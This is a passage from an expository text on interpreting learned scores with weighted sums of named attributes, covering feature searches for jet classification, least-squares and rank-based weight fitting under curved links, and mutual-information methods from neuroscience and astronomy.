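The candidate attributes were energy flow polynomials. Each one adds up products of the momentum shares of cells (z) and the angles between cells (θ). The simplest only add up powers of z, and others combine several cells at a time. Faucett and colleagues used 509 ways of combining cells, each with 15 choices of powers for z and θ. This gave 7,635 candidates, or 7,545 after they removed duplicates.

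The search repeats four steps:

1. Train a small neural network on the attributes chosen so far.
2. Find pairs of jets that this network and the image network order differently.
3. Calculate each candidate's ADO with the image network on those pairs alone.
4. Add the candidate with the highest ADO.

Without the second step, the search would favour candidates that repeat information the classifier already gets from mass. The method is also fast, because it trains one network per round instead of one per candidate.

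Starting from the six expert attributes, the search chose this one:

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

The sum runs over all sets of four cells a, b, c and d. Squaring z gives more weight to energetic particles, and the expression is sensitive to energy outside two clusters. Adding this attribute gave an AUC of 0.9528, and the remaining gap is within the uncertainty of 0.0003.

Adding the new attribute, however, left the ADO with the image network at 0.971. The seven attributes classified jets as well as the image network did but still ordered about 3% of pairs differently. This is a good result for someone who wants an accurate and simpler classifier, but the new attribute made almost no measurable difference to how well the attributes explained the image network's score.

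The choice of this attribute was also fairly arbitrary. Its ADO on the disputed pairs was 0.6207, while the third candidate on the list had an ADO of 0.6205 and brought the AUC to 0.9525. That candidate is the number of particles in the jet, which is much easier to explain than a sum over sets of four cells.

The choice of candidate attributes mattered more than their exact ranking. Theorists often prefer attributes that barely change when a particle splits in two or emits a very low-energy one, because these are easier to calculate. The best of these ranked 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507, so a search restricted to them would have left most of the gap open.

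In a second search, Faucett and colleagues started with only the jet's mass and momentum, which gave an AUC of 0.9119. Adding seven attributes raised the AUC to 0.9528, with an ADO of 0.974. When they guided the search with the true classes instead of the image network, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some background jets look so much like W jets that even an ideal classifier would get them wrong, and this version kept concentrating on them. Both versions add one attribute at a time, so they can miss pairs of attributes that are useful only together.

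Faucett and colleagues combined their attributes with a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. Their result is therefore a shortlist of attributes that are enough for accurate classification, without weights to show how much each one raises or lowers the score. An analyst could build a composite from the shortlist, but would have to fit the weights and measure the agreement again.

### Later uses of the search

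Whiteson, one of the three researchers who did the jet study, has since worked with colleagues to apply the method to electrons, muons and a hypothetical kind of jet that contains some dark matter. The table gives the AUC for each task. For the dark-matter jets, it shows the scenario with the largest gap between the expert attributes and the guiding network.

| Task | Expert attributes | With added attributes | Number added | Guiding network |
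|---|---|---|---|---|
| W jets | 0.9504 | 0.9528 | 1 | 0.9531 |
| Electrons | 0.945 | 0.970 | 1 | 0.972 |
| Muons, simulated | 0.807 | 0.857 | 5 | 0.857 |
| Muons, real collisions | 0.848 | 0.871 | 1 | 0.874 |
| Jets with dark matter | 0.736 | 0.747 | 1 | 0.776 |

For electrons, changing the allowed candidates led to a quite different attribute being chosen, but both attributes raised the AUC to 0.970. For simulated muons, several sets of attributes did about equally well. A successful search therefore shows that an attribute is sufficient, but others might do just as well.

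The simulated muon results also show that a less accurate classifier can match the guiding network's score more closely. The chosen attributes had the same AUC as the guiding network, 0.857, and an ADO with it of 0.900. An image network had a lower AUC, 0.841, but a higher ADO with the guiding network, 0.950.

In the study of jets with dark matter, *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson, 2022), the search left a gap in three of the six scenarios. Training a separate model for each candidate did no better, so the problem was probably the list of candidates. Much of the missing information came from particles with low momentum, which simulations may not represent reliably. Even with most of these particles removed, a gap of 0.021 remained in one scenario. Adding 200 attributes only reduced it to 0.010, although these jets contained just 60 particles on average.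 A list of 200 attributes would be of little use as an explanation even if it had closed the gap.

Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022), in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, replaced ADO with distance correlation, which is zero only when two sets of variables are independent. Their method scores each candidate together with the attributes already chosen, so it can recognise one that helps only in combination with them. They tested it on separating top-quark jets from background jets. When the classifier kept 30% of the top jets, it wrongly accepted one background jet in 1,249 using nine added attributes, compared with one in 1,212 using 17 attributes chosen by ADO. The difference is within the uncertainty, so the advantage is the shorter list. The best existing networks wrongly accepted fewer than one in 2,000.

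Das and colleagues also list an earlier classifier, a plain weighted sum of about 1,000 energy flow polynomials, with a figure of only 384. Neither method was used to select those polynomials, so the comparison is not quite fair to weighted sums. Still, a shortlist that works well in a neural network may work much worse in a composite.

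## Fitting the weights by correlation

Once an analyst has chosen a score, a sample of cases and a list of attributes, they can use ordinary linear regression (least squares) to find the weights that give the weighted sum its highest Pearson correlation with the score.

### The best weights

Take any composite c and any score s. The straight line that best predicts s from c has an average squared error of

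error = (1 − ρ²) × var(s)

Here ρ is the correlation between c and s, and var(s) is the variance of the score. This variance does not depend on the weights, so the weights that minimise the error also maximise the correlation. Least squares finds these weights, and the composite it returns never has a negative correlation with the score.

At the best weights, the remaining error has no correlation with any attribute. If the error still tended to be positive for long responses, a little more weight on length would reduce it. Genzel and Kutyniok (2018), in *The Mismatch Principle*, refer to this as the orthogonality principle. It means that the composite must have the same covariance with each attribute as the score has, where covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. With three attributes, the equation for the first is

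var(a₁)·w₁ + cov(a₁, a₂)·w₂ + cov(a₁, a₃)·w₃ = cov(a₁, s)

There is one such equation per attribute, so there are as many equations as weights. In matrix notation the solution is

w = V⁻¹q

where V is the table of covariances between the attributes and q is the list of their covariances with the score. The share of the score's variance that the composite accounts for, R², is the square of its correlation with the score:

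R² = (w₁·cov(a₁, s) + w₂·cov(a₂, s) + …) / var(s)

Least squares is also a special case of canonical correlation analysis, which takes two groups of variables and finds a weighted sum of each so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. If one group contains only the score, its weight only changes the score's unit and sign, so only the attributes' weights affect the strength of the correlation.

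Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used the full version in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. One of their datasets had 6,040 people who had rated films, each described by nine yes/no attributes for gender, age and occupation. A model had learned 50 internal features for each person from their film preferences. The strongest correlations between the attributes and the features were about three times as high as when the researchers shuffled the attributes between people. The full version is less suitable for explaining a given score, because it also fits the weights on the internal features. It finds the score that the attributes describe best, which may not be the one the model uses.

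### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores a set of responses, and people rate each response for detail, accuracy and politeness. All four variables are standardised, so their covariances are simply correlations. Detail and accuracy each correlate 0.6 with the score, and politeness correlates 0.2. Detail and accuracy correlate 0.5 with each other, and neither correlates with politeness. The equations are:

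w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.6

0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.6

w₃ = 0.2

Detail and accuracy play identical roles, so w₁ = w₂. That gives 1.5w₁ = 0.6, and both weights are 0.4. The composite is:

c = 0.4 × detail + 0.4 × accuracy + 0.2 × politeness

R² is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, so the correlation is √0.52 ≈ 0.72. Lu and colleagues' composites use weights whose squares sum to 1. Scaling the weights here in the same way would give 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33 and leave the correlation unchanged.

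Detail has a correlation of 0.6 with the score but a weight of only 0.4, because detailed responses also tend to be accurate. A response that is one standard deviation above average in detail is, on average, half a standard deviation above average in accuracy. This adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the composite, which makes up the difference. (Whether the reward model itself responds to detail in this way is a separate question.)

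Using the three correlations as weights, instead of solving the equations, counts the overlap between detail and accuracy twice. Politeness then gets a third of the weight of detail instead of half. The composite's correlation with the score falls only from 0.721 to 0.718, so a composite can correlate almost as well as possible even when its weights are not close to the best ones.

### Why a straight line can find the weights inside a curve

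The formula gives the weighted sum with the highest correlation whatever the relation between the attributes and the score. Sometimes an analyst can hope for more. Suppose the score really does depend on the attributes through one weighted sum, which then passes through a curve:

s = g(c) + noise

Statisticians call this a single-index model, and g is the link function. One example of g is the curve that converts a classifier's raw value into a probability. Even when g is curved, a method that fits straight lines often finds the right weights, up to an overall scale.

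Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, credit this result to papers that the statistician David Brillinger published in 1977 and 1982. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, give a short proof for attributes with a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. They split each attribute into a part proportional to c and a remainder that has no correlation with c. For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence. The remainder therefore contains no information about c, and so none about the score. Only the part proportional to c can covary with the score, which gives

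cov(aⱼ, s) = k × cov(aⱼ, c), where k = cov(g(c), c) / var(c)

The curve multiplies every attribute's covariance with the score by the same factor k, so it multiplies every weight by k too. Suppose the true composite is the one from the worked example and k is 0.5. The covariances with the score are then 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Least squares gives weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which are in the same ratio as before.

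Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a more general version. It covers any method that minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) penalty with a proper minimum, including logistic regression and some methods that limit the influence of outliers. The attributes don't have to be normal, but they must meet a linearity condition: among cases with the same value of c, the average of each attribute must be a linear function of c. All elliptical distributions meet this condition. Their contours of equal density are ellipses, or the equivalent in more dimensions, and some have much heavier tails than the normal. Neykov, Liu and Cai (2015) point out in *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models* that the condition depends on direction, so it only has to hold for the true composite. This rarely helps in practice because the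 analyst doesn't know the true composite in advance.

The link must also have a non-zero covariance with the composite, because otherwise k is zero. Balabdaoui and Thanei show that any link that never falls, and rises somewhere in the range of the data, meets this condition. For two cases drawn at random, the one with the higher composite never has the lower expected score, so the product of their differences in composite and expected score is never negative. For some pairs it is positive, because the link rises somewhere. The average of this product is twice the covariance, so the covariance must be positive.

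Fitting by correlation can fail when the link is U-shaped. If c is normal with an average of zero and the score is c², the high scores at the two ends cancel out, and the fitted weights shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Balabdaoui and Thanei simulated a range of cases with ten normal attributes and the link m·c⁴ + c³/m. Least squares estimated the direction well when m was small, because the rising cubic term dominates there, but badly when m was large and the symmetric term dominates.

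A link that falls and then rises can still work if it is lopsided. In *Merging Two Cultures*, Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2021) used least squares to recover the weights of 100 attributes from a score of |10 + c| plus noise. This V-shaped link has its minimum at c = −10, so if c is symmetric around zero, more cases lie on the rising side than the falling side. In another simulation, with a score of |c| plus noise, they used a neural network instead.

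The result also assumes that the list of attributes is complete enough. Properties missing from the list count as noise, which does no harm if they are independent of the listed attributes. But if a reward model's score depends on length and length isn't on the list, the weight on detail will probably include some of the effect of length, because the two are correlated.

### When the attributes are not normal

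Many useful attributes are counts or yes/no answers, whose distributions are far from normal. Suppose a score is exactly exp(a₁ + a₂ + a₃), where the three attributes are standardised and independent. The first is normally distributed, and the other two are yes/no properties, one present in half the cases and the other in one case in ten. The true weights are equal, but least squares gives weights in the ratio 1 : 0.76 : 2.19. The rare property has a standardised value of 3 when it is present. The exponential turns this into very high scores, which a linear function can fit only if the property has more weight.

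Collecting more cases would not fix this. Genzel and Kutyniok divide the error of least squares into a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of cases grows, and a bias, which doesn't.

Duan and Li show that the bias in direction is small if the attributes' departure from the linearity condition is small compared with R², so this bias is less of a concern for a composite that already fits well. The composite in the worked example has an R² of 0.52. Lu and colleagues' composite for new contacts has an R² of only 0.08, and one of its three attributes is the product of the other two, so the three cannot have a joint elliptical distribution. Treating its weights as the ones inside a curve would be risky.

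However, *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (2016) proves that the weights are still approximately proportional to the true ones for some non-normal attributes. In simulations for *Functional linear and single-index models* (2022), a linear method found the direction equally well whether the random inputs were normal or uniform between −3 and 3. But uniform inputs are symmetric and have no extreme values, so we can infer little about rare properties from this result.

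An analyst can roughly gauge how much the curve has distorted the weights by refitting them to the logarithm or the ranks of the score. If the ratios between the weights hardly change, the distortion is probably small. In the example with the rare property, fitting the logarithm gives exactly equal weights.

### A perfect composite with a correlation of 0.27

Even if the weights are right, a curved link can make the correlation look poor. Suppose the score is exp(c), and c is normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Anyone who knows c can calculate the score exactly, and the two put every case in the same order. For a standard deviation of σ, the correlation is

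ρ = σ / √(e^(σ²) − 1)

With σ = 2 this is 2/√(e⁴ − 1), or 0.27, so a straight line accounts for only 7% of the variance in the score. The correlation depends heavily on how widely the composite varies:

| Standard deviation of c | Correlation between c and exp(c) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.03 |

With σ = 2, a case with an average composite scores 1, a case two standard deviations above average scores 55, and one four standard deviations above scores 2,981. Cases more than four standard deviations above average, about one in 32,000, contribute half of the average squared score. A sample of a few thousand cases will usually contain none of them. The sample correlation will then tend to be higher than 0.27, and it can vary a good deal between samples. The weights will be unstable for the same reason, even though they would be right with unlimited data.

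Curves that flatten extreme scores usually lower the correlation less. If the score is 1 whenever a normally distributed composite is above its average and 0 otherwise, the correlation is still 0.80.

A low correlation can therefore mean that the attributes miss most of what determines the score, or that they capture it but the link between the composite and the score is strongly curved. Plotting the score against the composite often shows which is true. To make the shape of the link easier to see, Bhadra and colleagues suggest smoothing the plot by averaging the scores of cases with similar composite values.

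### Transforming the score

If the analyst knows the shape of the curve, the simplest remedy is to undo it. Taking the logarithm of the score in the exponential example raises the correlation from 0.27 to 1. If the score is a classifier's probability, the analyst can use the raw value from which it was computed.

If the shape of the link is unknown, the scores can be transformed using their ranks. In *Regression of ranked responses when raw responses are censored*, Donohue, Gamst and colleagues (2016) rank the n scores, divide each rank by n + 1, and replace the result with the matching point of a standard normal distribution. With 999 cases, the middle score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 3.09. They then fit the new values by ordinary least squares. They prove that this finds the right direction for any increasing link if the attributes and the noise are normally distributed, but their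 simulations show that the method is sensitive to this assumption.

Donohue and colleagues applied the method to a blood test for Alzheimer's disease, in which readings can shift between laboratory plates. They ranked the readings on each plate separately, assuming that the patients on different plates were similar. An analyst could similarly rank the responses to each prompt separately to remove differences between prompts. This assumes that the responses to different prompts vary about equally in quality, which may not hold if some prompts are much easier than others.

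### Using ranks

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs of cases that the two variables order the same way, minus the share that they order differently. Like Spearman's, it doesn't change when an increasing function is applied to the score, so both are 1 in the exponential example. Average decision ordering is a similar count for pairs from different classes.

Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are on different scales, so it is a mistake to compare a Kendall correlation in one study with a Pearson correlation in another. If the variables in the worked example are jointly normal, the composite has a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with the score, a Spearman correlation of 0.70 and a Kendall correlation of 0.51. This Kendall correlation means that the composite and the score order about 76% of pairs the same way.

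The analyst can keep the least-squares weights and report a rank correlation, or choose the weights to maximise the rank correlation itself. A. K. Han proposed the second approach in 1987, maximising the number of pairs that the weighted sum and the score rank in the same order. It works for any increasing link and doesn't require the attributes to have an elliptical distribution, so it would find the equal weights in the example with the rare property. Han's proof requires the analyst to name an attribute whose weight is above a known minimum. Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski (2016), in *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model*, consider this requirement quite unrealistic.

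Computation is a bigger obstacle. The number of orders in which a composite can rank m cases using d attributes grows roughly as m^(2(d−1)), which is about 10²⁴ for 1,000 cases and five attributes. Programs like the one Lu and colleagues use therefore search only some of the possible weights and may miss the best ones.

### Fitting the curve

Ranks discard the spacing between scores, which matters when a training procedure maximises an average. The analyst can keep the spacing by estimating the link itself. Balabdaoui and colleagues describe a two-step method. They split the cases at random and use one part to estimate the weights, for example by least squares. They then use the other part to fit a curve that never falls, choosing the one that predicts the score from the composite with the smallest squared error.

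An algorithm called pool adjacent violators finds this curve. It sorts the cases by the composite. Wherever the score drops from one case to the next, it replaces the two scores with their average, and it keeps merging neighbouring groups until no drops remain. Scores of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 8 become 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5, 5 and 8. The analyst can then report how much of the variance the curve accounts for on held-out cases. With enough data, that share would approach 100% in the exponential example.

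The curve needs more data than the weights do. Under suitable conditions, halving the typical error takes four times as many cases for the least-squares weights and about eight times as many for the curve.

This two-step method inherits any bias in the least-squares weights. The analyst can avoid this by fitting the weights and the curve together. Balabdaoui and colleagues describe one version, which draws many random sets of weights, fits the best never-falling curve to each, and keeps the set with the smallest error. With more than a few attributes, random draws are unlikely to land close to the best weights. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (2025) presents a more efficient algorithm for normally distributed attributes. With probability at least two thirds, the algorithm's error is at most a constant multiple of the smallest possible error, plus a small margin that the analyst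 chooses. This guarantee holds even if no curve of a weighted sum fits the score exactly, as is likely with a learned score.

None of these remedies works for a score that is highest in the middle of the composite's range and low at both ends. Reversing the order of the scores or stretching their scale still leaves similar scores at the two ends, and a curve that never falls cannot fit the second half, where the score falls. The analyst can add squares and products of the attributes to the list, which makes the composite harder to read, or fit the weights by mutual information, which does not require the score to only rise or only fall as the composite increases.

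## Fitting the weights by mutual information

Mutual information compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if the variables were independent. For a composite c and a learned score s, it is

I(c; s) = Σ p(c, s) × log [ p(c, s) / (p(c) × p(s)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. For continuous variables, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

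Suppose c is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the score is c². The correlation is 0, as with the U-shaped link in the last section. Three pairs can occur, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability 1/3. A score of 1 has a probability of 2/3, so if the variables were independent, the pair (−1, 1) would have a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. It occurs 1.5 times as often as that, and so does (1, 1). The pair (0, 0) occurs 3 times as often as it would under independence. The mutual information is therefore

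(log₂ 1.5 + log₂ 3 + log₂ 1.5) / 3 = 0.92 bits

Mutual information also equals H(s) − H(s|c). H(s) is the entropy of the score, which measures how uncertain someone is about the score before seeing it, and H(s|c) is the average uncertainty left once they know c. In this example, H(s) is 0.92 bits and H(s|c) is 0, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

### Changing the scale

Mutual information stays the same under any invertible (undoable) transformation of either variable, so taking the logarithm of a positive score, cubing it or reversing it doesn't change the result. Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023), in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, checked this on pairs of normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.6, which have a mutual information of 0.22 nats. They replaced one variable, y, with y + 0.5y³ and then with ln(y + 5.5), and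 their estimates were still centred on the true value.

Mutual information doesn't change when either variable undergoes an invertible transformation, which suits learned scores because their scales are often arbitrary. It also means that the composites c, 10c and −c are equally informative, so the analyst has to fix the size and sign of the weights by convention. The transformation doesn't have to preserve order, so swapping the top and bottom halves of the scale also leaves the mutual information unchanged.

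### The normal case

If the composite and the score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, mutual information depends only on ρ. The entropy of a normal variable is ½ ln(2πe × variance). Among cases with the same composite, the variance of the score shrinks from var(s) to (1 − ρ²) × var(s). Subtracting the two entropies gives

I(c; s) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

If the attributes and the score are jointly normal, every composite is jointly normal with the score, and their mutual information rises whenever ρ², their squared correlation, rises. The weights that maximise the correlation therefore also maximise the mutual information, and least squares finds them in one step.

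The formula also helps in reading values in bits:

| Correlation (jointly normal variables) | Mutual information in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 |

*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) describes mutual information as how much the region where an unknown value probably lies shrinks. For a single normally distributed score, each bit halves the standard deviation. The composite of detail, accuracy and politeness in the last section had a correlation of 0.72 with the score, which corresponds to 0.53 bits. Among responses with the same composite value, the score's standard deviation is therefore 69% of its overall standard deviation.

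### Searching for the most informative weights

Outside the normal case there is no formula for the best weights, so a program has to search for them. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2003), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, developed a widely used method called maximally informative dimensions to find what makes a visual neuron fire when an animal looks at natural scenes. They assumed that the chance of a spike (a single firing) depends on a weighted sum of the pixels, through a curve of any shape. The pixels correspond to the attributes and the spike to the score.

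The program starts from a guess at the weights, for which one of the images shown to the neuron is good enough. It projects every image onto these weights, which gives each image one number, x. It then draws two histograms of x, one for all images and one for the images that led to a spike. If the histograms are identical, x is useless for predicting spikes. The difference between them gives the information per spike:

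I = Σ P(x | spike) × log₂ [ P(x | spike) / P(x) ]

For example, if half of all images have a positive x but 90% of the spikes come from those images, a two-bin histogram gives 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits.

Next, the program works out how to change the weights by comparing, at each value of x, the average image that led to a spike with the average of all images with that x. If the weights were right, the two averages would be the same, because nothing except x would affect the chance of a spike. If the spike images are brighter in one corner, the weights on that corner are probably wrong. The program multiplies these differences by the slope of the firing curve at each x and adds them up to get the gradient, the direction in which the information rises fastest. It moves the weights in that direction to the best point it can find, then repeats the process.

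A search that accepts only improvements can stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the information although better weights exist further away. Sharpee and colleagues therefore used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that lowers the information. The probability of accepting such a change is e^(ΔI/T), where ΔI is the change in information, which is negative, and T is a "temperature" that starts at 1 and falls by 5% after each round. A loss of 0.1 has a 90% chance of being accepted at the start, but only 14% when T has fallen to 0.05.

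A learned score is a number, not an event like a spike, so an analyst has to adapt the method. One option is to treat a score in the top 10% as the "spike". Another is to sort the scores into several groups and use the general formula for mutual information. The first option makes it easy to calculate the most information a weighted sum could capture. Sharpee and colleagues had to show the same images repeatedly to estimate the total information a spike carries, because neurons are noisy. A model normally gives the same case the same score every time, so the total for a top-10% event is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

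### How well the search worked

Sharpee and colleagues tested the method on simulated neurons, whose true weights they knew. One neuron fired when a weighted sum of the 900 pixels in a patch of a photograph passed a noisy threshold. With about 50,000 spikes, the overlap between the estimated and true weights was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The least-squares formula reached only 0.14, even with the exact firing probabilities, which amounts to having unlimited data. It did poorly because of the threshold combined with the strongly non-normal statistics of photographs. On artificial images with normal statistics and the same covariances, it recovered the weights.

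Another simulated neuron was tested on recordings of someone reading English prose and someone reading Russian prose. The sounds had different statistics, but separate searches on the two recordings found almost the same 500 weights, and both sets matched the true ones. An analyst could run a similar check by fitting a composite on two different populations of cases and comparing the weights.

A third neuron fired if either of two weighted sums was far from zero. One set of weights captured about 60% of the total information, but random weights often captured as much, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are so alike that almost any weighted sum is correlated with the right one. Attributes can be strongly correlated too, so a composite with high information may still have the wrong weights. Two sets of weights together captured about 90%, the same as the true pair to within the noise.

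When a score depends on two weighted sums and the inputs are correlated, fitting only one sum can also give weight to irrelevant attributes, as Sharpee and colleagues show. *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* reports that, for 47 real neurons, searching for three sets of weights jointly explained more information about new responses than searching for them one after another. But a joint search needs histograms in several dimensions, and the number of bins grows quickly with the number of dimensions. *Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models* (Fitzgerald, Rowekamp and colleagues, 2011) gives this as the reason the method can identify only a few sets of weights.

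### The same thing as fitting a free curve

*The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction* (Williamson, Sahani and Pillow, 2015) showed that fitting the weights by mutual information is a form of maximum likelihood, which chooses the model under which the observed data are most probable. In this case, the model uses a link function r(x) to convert the weighted sum x into an expected number of spikes. The actual counts vary around r(x) according to the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events.

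The log-likelihood is, apart from a constant, the sum of ln r(x) over all spikes minus the sum of r(x) over all images. If the link function can take any height in each bin of the histogram, the height that maximises the likelihood is the number of spikes in the bin divided by the number of images in it. With these heights, the second sum equals the total number of spikes, whatever the weights. The first sum, divided by the number of spikes, equals the information per spike plus a constant. The weights that maximise the information therefore also maximise the likelihood.

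So searching for the most informative weights means fitting a composite and a link function together, without restricting the shape of the link. The same reasoning works for continuous scores, because H(s) doesn't depend on the weights, and making H(s|c) small means predicting the score from c as well as possible. If the noise around the link is normal and has constant variance, this is equivalent to minimising the squared error around a curve of any shape. The curve can both rise and fall, unlike the monotone curves in the last section.

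The equivalence also exposes a weakness of maximally informative dimensions, which Williamson and colleagues warn may miss the most informative weights if the spikes are not Poisson. One reason is that the formula averages only over spikes, although the absence of a spike is informative too. This omission matters little when the event is rare. But if the event is a score above the median, its absence is as informative as its presence, so the general formula, which counts both, is the better choice.

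### Estimating mutual information from a sample

Mutual information is harder to estimate than a correlation because it depends on the whole joint distribution of the composite and the score. The simplest method is to sort the values of each into bins and put the observed proportions into the formula for mutual information. The result is usually too high, because random unevenness in the counts can look like a relationship between the variables. If the variables are unrelated, the excess is roughly (m − 1)(n − 1) / (2N) nats, where m and n are the numbers of bins for the two variables and N is the number of cases.

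This bias can hide a weak relation. Lu and colleagues' score for grades covers 786 students. With that sample and ten bins for each variable, two unrelated variables would appear to share about 0.07 bits. Normal variables with a correlation of 0.3, about what their composite achieved, share the same amount. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing neural data, includes six methods for correcting this bias, which it warns can be as large as the true information.

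Fitting the weights makes the estimate of mutual information even less reliable, because the search tends to pick weights for which the estimate happens to be too high. The analyst should therefore compute the final estimate on held-out cases. The analyst can also shuffle the scores among the cases and repeat the whole fit. Any information found in the shuffled data is spurious.

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. For each case, they find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in a plot of the composite against the score. They then count the cases within that distance on the composite alone and on the score alone. If the variables are unrelated, many cases that are close on one will be far apart on the other, which raises the counts, so low counts indicate a strong relation.

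Piras and colleagues developed an estimator that describes the joint distribution as a mixture of a few normal distributions. It adds components until they no longer improve the fit to held-out data, then calculates the mutual information of the mixture. It repeats the fit on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty. In tests with 200 cases, its estimates agreed well with the true values and took about a second. The nearest-neighbour estimator was faster and usually accurate, but somewhat biased for some distributions. On resampled data, its estimates were four times too high because resampling creates exact duplicates that look like fine structure.

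Neural estimators train a network T to give high values to real pairs of composite and score and low values to shuffled pairs. The average of T over real pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over shuffled pairs, is never more than the true mutual information. The network and the composite's weights can therefore be trained together by maximising this difference. In Piras and colleagues' resampling test, a neural estimator was accurate on average but noisier and about a hundred times slower than theirs.

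A composite's mutual information with the score involves only two variables, however many attributes the composite contains. This is a big advantage because the number of cases needed to estimate mutual information grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*.

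### Infinite information

If a continuous score is an exact function of a continuous composite, their mutual information is usually infinite. Someone who knows the composite can work out the score to any number of decimal places, and each further digit adds information. When the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which also grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

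Estimates from a sample stay finite, but they then mostly reflect the estimator's settings, such as the number of bins. With ten equally full bins, the highest possible value is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and with 100 bins it is 6.6. Butakov and colleagues describe how this problem affected studies that measured the information between a network's input and its layers. One remedy is to add a little random noise. If the score is normally distributed and the noise has a tenth of its standard deviation, even a perfect composite reaches only 3.3 bits.

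Adding noise to the score makes mutual information depend on the score's scale, which it otherwise doesn't. The same amount of noise blurs small differences more than large ones, so adding it to the logarithm of the score gives a different result from adding it to the score itself. The analyst therefore has to decide which differences in the score matter. Most composites of a few attributes leave out much of what affects the score, so they don't need added noise.

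### Finding products and ratios

Beneddine (2022) used a neural estimator to search for products of powers, such as a₁² / a₂, in *Nonlinear input feature reduction for data-based physical modeling*. Many physical laws depend on such products. As with the jet attribute D₂, taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum whose weights are the exponents, here 2 log a₁ − log a₂. The algorithm takes absolute values first, and zeros have to be removed or replaced.

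In the main test, the outcome was (z + 3) × cos(2πz), with z = a₁² / a₂, multiplied by random noise. The cosine makes the outcome rise and fall as z increases, so even without noise the correlation between z and the outcome was only 0.04. Beneddine gave the algorithm 4,000 cases and 14 attributes, 12 of them irrelevant. The algorithm dropped those 12 and returned a₂^3.01 / a₁^5.99, which is almost exactly z⁻³.

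The exponents are in the right ratio, 2 to 1, but their size and sign differ from those in z. Mutual information is the same for z and z⁻³, and a penalty on large exponents determined their size. Beneddine rescales the result so that the smallest exponent is 1, which gives a₂ / a₁². This is 1/z, so for positive values it still ranks the cases in reverse.

When the outcome depended on two products, Beneddine had to find them one at a time and penalise similarity between the second and the first. Searching for both at once would not have worked, because a₁ and a₂ already contain all the information about the outcome. All the tests used artificial data. A version that also accounted for physical units needed several penalties tuned by trial and error.

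### How astronomers read learned variables

Astronomers have used mutual information to interpret latent variables, the few numbers into which a neural network compresses each input. Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles*, studied simulated halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. Their network compressed a three-dimensional map of each halo into a few latent variables and used these to predict the density at any distance from the centre.

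They then estimated the mutual information between each latent variable and the true density at each distance. One variable was most informative about the density at about 0.3 times the halo's radius, and another was most informative about the region beyond the halo's edge. Three variables were enough, and a fourth had almost no information about the density at any distance. The curves show where each variable matters but not whether a higher value means more or less dark matter, so they also changed one variable at a time to see how the predicted densities changed.

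Piras and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own estimator and found similar curves. They also looked at a network that compresses the spectra of stars into 128 latent variables. One variable was closely related to the speed at which a star moves towards or away from us, and another to both its temperature and mass. An earlier analysis with 40 bins had found much the same pattern, but probably overestimated some of the weaker relations.

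Guarneri, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *QUEST*, trained a network on 18,221 spectra of quasars, the very bright centres of some galaxies, and compared its latent variables with properties from a catalogue. Most of the latent variables were related to several properties. One was strongly related to both brightness and black hole mass. The researchers attribute this to how the survey selected quasars.

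In *pop-cosmos*, Van den Bussche, Deger and colleagues (2026) found that five latent variables could describe the visible light of 90,000 simulated galaxies. They matched the variables to the mass of the stars, recent star formation, dust and two aspects of the state of the gas. The age of the stars and their heavy-element content were each spread over several variables.

These studies mostly test one named property at a time, and none fits a weighted sum of properties to a latent variable. If a latent variable shares information with two correlated properties, pairwise mutual information cannot show whether it depends on both. Van den Bussche and colleagues partly address this with conditional mutual information, which measures how much information one variable adds once others are known. They used it to find which wavelengths each latent variable affects, given the other four, but not to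 separate the named properties.

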